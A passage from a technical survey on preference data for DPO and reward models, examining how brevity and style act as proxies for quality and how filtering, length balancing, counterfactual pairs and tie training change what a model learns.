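In the "sometimes solved" pairs, the chosen solution was always correct and shorter. A developer could easily have collected these pairs to teach correctness. Training on them cut output length by 42% and left accuracy about the same.

This result comes close to directly showing a model learning brevity from pairs that also rewarded correctness, although Hong and colleagues did not present it that way. The evidence is limited because the model already solved 92% of the problems, which left little room to improve, and because a few hundred pairs may be too few to teach mathematics, even though they were enough to teach the model to write less.

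Training on pairs in which both solutions were wrong also shortened the output, by 26%. A model can therefore learn to write shorter answers even when the chosen answers are wrong, so a developer has to check accuracy separately, as Hong and colleagues did.

### Why the fault is easy to miss

Readers notice padding and may notice errors, but they can't easily notice that a fact is missing. Someone who reads a clear three-sentence answer about a medicine can't know that an earlier version of the model also mentioned a dangerous interaction.

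Judges can also miss the loss of correct claims. After the imitation stage, Chen and colleagues' model made a quarter fewer correct claims, yet GPT-4o rated its answers about equal to the original's. On LongFact, whose questions call for at least several paragraphs, correct claims fell from 36.8 to 26.2 per answer while the win rate was 55.7%. GPT-4o may have rewarded the smaller share of errors, which would be reasonable. But a developer who looked only at precision and win rate would have seen higher precision, a roughly even win rate, and no sign of the lost claims.

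The metrics may also leave out a check on completeness. FActScore, a common measure of precision, originally penalised answers with fewer than ten claims. Lin and colleagues left the penalty out because they assumed their separate test of instruction following would catch answers with too little detail. Keeping the penalty would not have helped much, since a model could cut its answers from 40 claims to 20 without triggering it.

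Evaluations that adjust for length can add to the problem. Lambert explains that AlpacaEval and WildBench correct for length so that models with shorter, useful answers can win. But the correction may also favour answers that are short because they omit something the user needed.

### The case for brevity

Brevity can also be part of what makes an answer good, because reading takes time. An answer that buries one useful sentence in four paragraphs is worse than the sentence alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people usually reject padded answers. Lambert notes that the Llama 3 models did extremely well on Chatbot Arena, and that people generally attribute this to the models being more succinct and clever than others of the time.

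*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted the reasons behind people's choices into categories. "Concise" applied to 15% of the data and was most common for general knowledge and sports. Fine-tuning on that part of the data shortened responses by 60%. But the category also includes preferences for simpler explanations and simpler language, which don't always require fewer words. Some of the 60% reduction may therefore come from the model learning to write less when people wanted something easier to follow.

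Answers can also become shorter and more accurate at the same time. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant of DPO that produced answers about three-quarters as long as ordinary DPO's and scored 3.8 points higher on question answering and 1.3 points higher on mathematics.

The case for shorter answers is even stronger for reasoning models. Hong and colleagues found that a model could solve more than 90% of their training problems in about 2,200 tokens, but used 7,000 on average. Before LCPO training, the model also wrote more on the easiest MATH-500 problems than on slightly harder ones.

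Brevity is still not a good preference on every prompt. According to Lambert, average users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones. A model that has learned only to prefer brevity, and not how much each question needs, will shorten its answer about a tax return, which should be long, as well as its answer about a sports result.

### Telling a preference from a substitution

To check whether training taught a model more than brevity, we can compare it with the original model prompted to be brief. If the trained model does no better at the same length, training may have taught it little else. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports such a comparison for models that answer questions about images. Asking for concise answers in the system prompt lowered the benchmark score to 52.36, while training on concise pairs selected with detailed criteria raised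 it slightly above the original model's score, to 61.01, so that training evidently taught the model more than brevity.

The developer can also list the claims in the old and new answers and mark each missing claim as wrong, irrelevant or needed. Dropping mostly wrong and irrelevant claims is an improvement, but if the model drops correct, necessary claims at about the same rate as errors, it is just writing less. The developer should always report the number of correct claims alongside precision.

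Test questions should include some that need long answers, such as requests for every side effect of a drug. A model that has learned to be relevant should still answer these at length. Hong and colleagues' model passed a version of this test, writing longer solutions for harder problems after training. Pairs of a long accurate answer and a short inaccurate one, like the 250 conflicting pairs in the earlier example, test the same thing in a reward model.

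Rewriting critiques can help separate the effects of content and style on a model that judges them. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict experts' ratings of critiques. Most of the improvement came from recognising low-quality critiques. Many of these were written by models, so the judge might have spotted them by their style. The researchers therefore also tested it on rewritten critiques, where it kept its advantage over the original model. They conclude that spurious cues such as style can't account for all of the gain. To test for brevity in particular, a developer could rewrite each critique at two lengths with the same argument and check whether the rating changes.

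## Changing the data

Developers can also change the preference pairs instead of the loss or the reward model. Some changes are meant to improve the pairs in general, and others to remove the correlation between one attribute, such as length, and being preferred.

### Better answers or a better contrast

A developer could spend a budget on better chosen answers or on a clearer difference between the chosen and rejected ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two. They gathered five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on pairs from different ranks. This Llama 3.1 model had learned from worked examples but not from preferences, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7% before DPO.

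| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 62.2% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 58.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 59.4% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 58.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 61.3% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 58.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 56.1% |

Replacing the best chosen answers with low-ranked ones lowered the win rate by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected answers with high-ranked ones lowered it by only 2.9 points.

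Worse chosen answers also narrow the gap between the chosen and rejected answers in a pair, so the researchers then tested the two factors separately on the original UltraFeedback answers. When the chosen answers stayed the same, widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points on the reward model's scale raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. When the gap stayed at about 3.5 points, better chosen answers raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%.

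Pan and colleagues also derive a formula for the policy that DPO aims at. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two answers in a pair are independent, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

They argue from this that the quality of rejected answers often matters little, because making bad answers worse changes the ratio mainly where chosen answers are rare.

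Rejected answers matter a great deal for a proxy attribute. Suppose 30% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers contain a list, and lists are unrelated to everything else. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of a list by about 220. If 30% of rejected answers also contained lists, the odds would not change. A developer who concludes from Pan and colleagues' result that rejected answers can come from anywhere could easily introduce a style difference between chosen and rejected answers.

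### Weak answers can still teach

Geng and colleagues, whose experiment with bold headings showed DPO overshooting its examples, also tested whether weak answers can improve a stronger model. They started from the same Tülu model as Pan and colleagues. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer, the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, and no judge compared the answers.

| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
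|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected answers) | 45.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen answers) | 57.5 | 17.8 |
| Tülu before DPO | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Tülu after DPO on these pairs | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu after DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The Tülu 3 data contain answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o did the judging. The weak pairs matched them.

In an earlier test with UltraFeedback answers from weaker models, imitating the answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Geng and colleagues explain the difference with a logistic regression model. Training on either of two weak teachers may move the student in a poor direction, but the difference between the teachers still points toward the truth if one is more accurate. Their other errors are mostly unrelated to the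 student's, so for a while training on the difference improves the student.

The Tülu model performed much better than the model that wrote its chosen answers. This contradicts a claim by Pan and colleagues that the quality of the chosen answers effectively limits what the trained model can learn.

The remaining disagreement is smaller. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from seven sizes of Qwen model and found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses helped only up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pan and colleagues' gaps may already have been past that point, which would explain why widening them did so little.

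The studies differ more on whether improving the chosen answers keeps helping. Geng and colleagues found little further gain once the chosen answers were as good as the starting model's own, while Pan and colleagues found large gains. The choice of benchmarks explains some of this difference. In the table above, going from low to best chosen answers adds 22.2 points across Pan and colleagues' five benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 contributes 10.7 of those points, but it is one of 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' study.

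Training on pairs in which the preferred answer is better doesn't always improve a model. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B Qwen model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. During training, it became less likely to produce either answer in a pair, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour.

Neither study separates quality from style. A reward model's ranking can reflect formatting, and larger models may differ from smaller ones in length and tone as well as accuracy. Improving the pairs overall can therefore raise benchmark scores without making a proxy attribute, such as length, any less predictive of the winner.

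### Removing pairs in the wrong order

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) audited five public DPO datasets by scoring both answers in every pair with a reward model. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. In the fifth, a set of coding pairs, the chosen answer scored higher in a larger share of pairs.

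Deleting the disagreements raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's average score over 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points on each of the five datasets.

The researchers then combined the datasets into a mixture called UltraMix. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen answer that scored above a minimum and higher than the rejected one. This first version did worse than TuluDPO, the best single dataset, on coding and instruction following, so they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning. The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.

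| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO without the disagreements | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| Mixture filtered only by reward-model agreement | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

A mixture filtered only by agreement with the reward model did worse than TuluDPO, so agreement alone was not enough. The prompts and the balance of tasks also mattered.

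The 20–30% is the rate at which the reward model disagreed with the dataset's labels, and some of those disagreements must be the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues found that this model, FsfairX, has a strong bias toward bold type. An audit that uses it will tend to flag pairs whose labels rightly favor a plain answer over a bold one.

In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, suppose an auditing model always picks the accurate answer when it is also the shorter one, but picks at random when accuracy and brevity conflict. Deleting the pairs where it disagrees with the recorded preference removes all 50 in which a short accurate answer lost, 75 of the 150 in which a long accurate answer won, and 50 of the 100 in which a short inaccurate answer won. The data look cleaner because the accurate answer wins 94% of the remaining pairs, up from 85%. But the shorter answer now wins 91%, up from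 80%, and only half of the conflicting pairs remain.

Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's biases may affect their labels. They report similar results with a second reward model, but two models trained on similar public data could easily share a bias.

### Balancing length

A developer who already suspects that length is standing in for the intended property can balance the data by removing pairs until the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues tried this on three datasets, with mixed results.

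In the 1,000-pair example, the shorter answer wins 800 pairs and the longer one wins 200. Balancing them means discarding 600 of the 800 at random:

| | Accurate answer is shorter | Accurate answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer wins | 175 | 150 |
| Accurate answer loses | 50 | 25 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model as before gives accuracy the same weight, 1.52, but the weight on brevity falls from 1.12 to −0.27, so the model now scores long answers higher. Accurate answers were shorter in three-quarters of the original pairs, so short answers should have won more than half the time, and the balancing removed that advantage too.

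Keeping about 262 of the 800 pairs instead of 200 would bring the weight on brevity to zero. But a developer can work out that number only by measuring accuracy separately, and a developer who has measured accuracy could correct the labels directly.

The developer could also balance the pairs before looking at which answer won, by counting each of the 250 conflicting pairs three times, so that the accurate answer is the longer one in half of the data. This changes neither weight, because the accurate answer wins as often as before within each column of the table, and the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly those rates. Balancing can't remove a preference that the labels contain, but it can help a model that measures accuracy imprecisely, because brevity no longer predicts accuracy.

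### Revisions and counterfactual pairs

Developers can write new pairs that differ only in the intended property, instead of selecting from existing pairs. In CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), a stronger model makes small improvements to an answer. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

Suppose the original answer says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 and the revision changes only the year. The text before the year is identical in both answers, so its terms in the DPO update cancel exactly. The words after the year are also the same, but they follow different text, so their terms nearly, but not exactly, cancel. Almost all of the update therefore acts on the year. If the two answers were written independently, every difference in wording, length and layout would contribute to the update.

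The reviser has to leave everything else unchanged, or the pairs will have the same skew as the edited answers described earlier. A change in tone would be harder to catch than a change in length.

A counterfactual pair is made by changing one thing on purpose. If the content changes but the length stays fixed, length can't explain the label. A pair that differs only in length shows how much length should count.

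The second kind needs a label, and the right label isn't always obvious. Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests suggest that padding usually makes an answer worse. Other changes, such as a different but equally clear layout, may not affect quality.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that add pairs of this sort. RRM (2025), a method for training robust reward models, adds neutral pairs, in which neither answer should win. Another 2025 method adds counterfactual pairs to reduce length bias. Both keep many of the added pairs after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training.

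The answers in a neutral pair can both be bad. If both were written for other prompts, they are equally unhelpful, so a reward model that prefers the longer one is responding to something other than helpfulness.

### How tie training works

Tie training applies the same idea without a new loss function. Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good answers to the ordinary preference pairs and pick the winner of each tie at random. To prevent random labels from favouring the longer answer by chance, a developer can instead include each tie twice, once with each answer as the winner.

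Developers can get ties from annotators who mark two answers as about equally good. Some companies collect these ratings and then discard them. Developers can also create ties by asking a model to change an answer in many ways that don't affect its quality, and then checking that the quality is the same.

It may seem that random labels would teach nothing. Write $m$ for the difference between the two implicit rewards. Averaged over both orders, the DPO loss on a tie is

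$$-\tfrac12\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big].$$

If the model scores both answers equally, $m = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the longer answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.13. A label that disagrees raises the loss more than one that agrees lowers it, so training pushes $m$ toward zero and stops pushing once it gets there.

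The two answers in a tie are equally good, so the weight on quality has no effect on $m$, and the only way to reduce $m$ is to reduce the weights on whatever else differs. Nobody has to identify those attributes first. If the answers differ in length, politeness and number of lists, training on the tie affects the weights on all three. It doesn't change the weight on an attribute that never differs within a tie.

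In the simplified theory from earlier, ties leave the mean difference $\mu$ of the ordinary pairs as it was, except that these pairs are now a smaller share of the data. They also add variation in the proxy attributes to $\Sigma$, which lowers the weights that fit. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ the variance of each proxy attribute within them, and $\sigma^2$ its variance within ties. If the proxy attributes vary independently of one another, Moya and colleagues prove that

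$$\frac{\text{weight on proxies with ties}}{\text{weight on proxies without ties}} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\sigma^2/\lambda_0 = 5$, this is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 5} = 0.375,$$

so ties that make up a quarter of the data remove at least 62.5% of the weight.

| Share of ties | $\sigma^2/\lambda_0 = 1$ | $\sigma^2/\lambda_0 = 5$ |
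|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The contrast within each tie matters. In the second column, 10% of ties with large differences in the proxy have a larger effect than 25% of ties with ordinary differences.

The formula is exact when the proxy is uncorrelated with quality, and correlation makes ties more effective. For one proxy and one measure of quality with correlation $\rho$, the same algebra replaces $\lambda_0$ with $\lambda_0(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.6$, the 0.375 falls to 0.28. When quality and brevity nearly always go together, ordinary pairs provide little evidence about which one matters, so a modest number of ties can be enough to show which one does.

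### Ties when quality is hard to measure

The formula assumes that the model measures the two answers in a tie as equally good. A model that measures quality imprecisely will measure a difference where there is none. We can check whether ties still help by adding them to the earlier example, in which such a model put weights of 0.16 on quality and 0.15 on brevity.

Let a quarter of the data be ties whose brevity differences have five times the usual variance. The model's measure of quality still varies within ties, because of its noise. The weights become 0.16 and 0.05, and the model picks the better of two ordinary answers this often:

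| | Correlation 0.6, as in training | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 79% | 70% | 61% |
| With ties | 77% | 74% | 71% |
| Ignoring brevity entirely | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Including ties lowers accuracy by about one point on data like the training data, because brevity was a useful clue there, and raises it by ten points when the correlation reverses. If brevity varied no more within ties than within ordinary pairs, accuracy under the reversed correlation would rise only from 61% to 63%.

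A developer who judges the change by accuracy on held-out pairs would see a small loss and might reject it, because the benefit appears only on pairs where the correlation is weaker or reversed.

### Results with ties

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on the small neural network and the hotel recommendations described earlier. When ties made up 25% of the network's data, its accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%. This improvement required about 32,000 training pairs. With little data, random error in the learned weights hid the benefit.

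For the hotel task, the researchers created "informative ties" by pairing hotels of nearly equal true value whose irrelevant attributes, such as street number and lobby size, differed as much as possible. They also created a second set of ties whose irrelevant attributes differed less. In each case they added 30% ties to the ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Correlated, as in training | Not correlated | Reversed |
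|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Extra training data can't explain the ten-point difference between the two kinds of tie under reversal, since both models were trained on the same number of pairs. It could explain part of the rise from 64% to 77%, because the models with ties were trained for more steps and the original single pass may have been too short. A run with the same number of additional ordinary pairs would show whether it does.

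The last row is also odd. A model that still relied a little on the irrelevant attributes should do worse when the correlation reverses than when it disappears, but this model did four points better when it reversed. Perhaps the uncorrelated test has harder pairs, or the model handles unusual combinations of attributes poorly. In either case, 83% is only a rough measure of the remaining reliance.

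Like the earlier hotel results, these come from experiments with a one-billion-parameter model and artificial attributes. No published experiment has yet shown that tie training reduces verbosity or sycophancy in a model trained on natural preference data.

### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties help more than others. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already rates the two answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues use this fact to pick a small number of ties from a larger pool.

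They first train a model on ordinary pairs alone. Their more exact method then estimates how much each tie would lower the model's reliance on irrelevant attributes, which requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss function's curvature. A second method needs less computation. It computes only the margin $m$ for each tie and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction, where the model has a strong preference and should have none. The researchers prove that, under some assumptions about how the ties vary, no other rule based only on margins has a larger expected effect, at least for small changes.

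They tested both methods on a version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers always wins, and in training it usually has more emojis. The test data reverse this. To make a tie, the researchers paired the safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. With 500 ties, accuracy under reversal was:

| Task | Ties picked at random | Ties with the largest margins |
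|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The method that needs fewer resources did about as well as the more exact one on hotels and slightly better on emojis.

These ties are reliable because a program made them. If people or an AI judge had assembled the pool, some pairs would not really be ties, and the model might have a large margin on them for a good reason. Selecting the pairs with the largest margins would then pick out a disproportionate share of these false ties. Suppose 5% of the pool are false ties, and their margins are typically three times as large as those of true ties. If both kinds of margin are normally distributed around zero, false ties make up about 28% of the tenth of the pool with the largest margins. Randomly labelling those false ties would teach the model to ignore real differences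 in quality. The researchers say their study does not address how to build reliable ties.

### A judge who can't recognise a tie

Tie training shifts the difficulty to deciding whether two answers are equally good. If length biases the judge, the ties will be systematically wrong.

Suppose the judge scores an answer as its quality plus $b$ times its length. The judge then calls two answers equal when the longer one's quality is lower by $b$ times the difference in length. Training on these ties pushes the model to be indifferent between the two answers, which it can do only by giving length $b$ times as much weight as quality. So the model learns the judge's preference for length instead of learning to ignore length.

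Supporters of tie training accept this limit and present the method as a remedy for models that learn the wrong thing from correct labels, not for wrong labels. It can still help if some judgements are more careful than others. A developer might use quick verdicts for most pairs and have experts check a few thousand ties against sources. Training on those ties would reduce the weight on features that impress a hurried reader but not an expert, though not on features that mislead both.

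If a developer identifies near-equal answers and asks which is slightly better, the judge's small preference for length or polish can easily decide the verdict. Training on such verdicts would strengthen that bias. Labelling the pairs at random avoids this because length and polish then have no effect on which answer is marked as better.

Pairs in which the better answer has less of the proxy push the model away from the proxy more per example than ties do. If the proxy is brevity, one such pair is a long accurate answer that beats a short inaccurate one. But these pairs only work for attributes that someone has named and measured. Too many of them can also overshoot, as length balancing did above, whereas a tie stops pushing once the model is indifferent between the two answers.

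### Prompts where length matters

Balancing a dataset by length can also remove information the model needs. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that it hurt results on prompts where length matters. A request for a 500-word essay is one example. If the longer answer wins on most such prompts, it usually should, so a developer who balances the whole dataset will discard good pairs to offset an unrelated bias in other pairs.

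Balancing each kind of prompt separately avoids some of this damage. If the categories are fine enough, a developer could balance short factual questions and leave essays alone. Allowing ties lets judges decide for each pair whether the difference in length matters. If the user asked for 500 words, a careful judge would not call a 200-word essay and a 500-word one a tie.

The model may still generalise too far. If nearly all the ties come from short factual questions, it could learn that length never matters, even in essays. Adding ordinary pairs in which a fuller answer wins on prompts that need one would help it learn to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.
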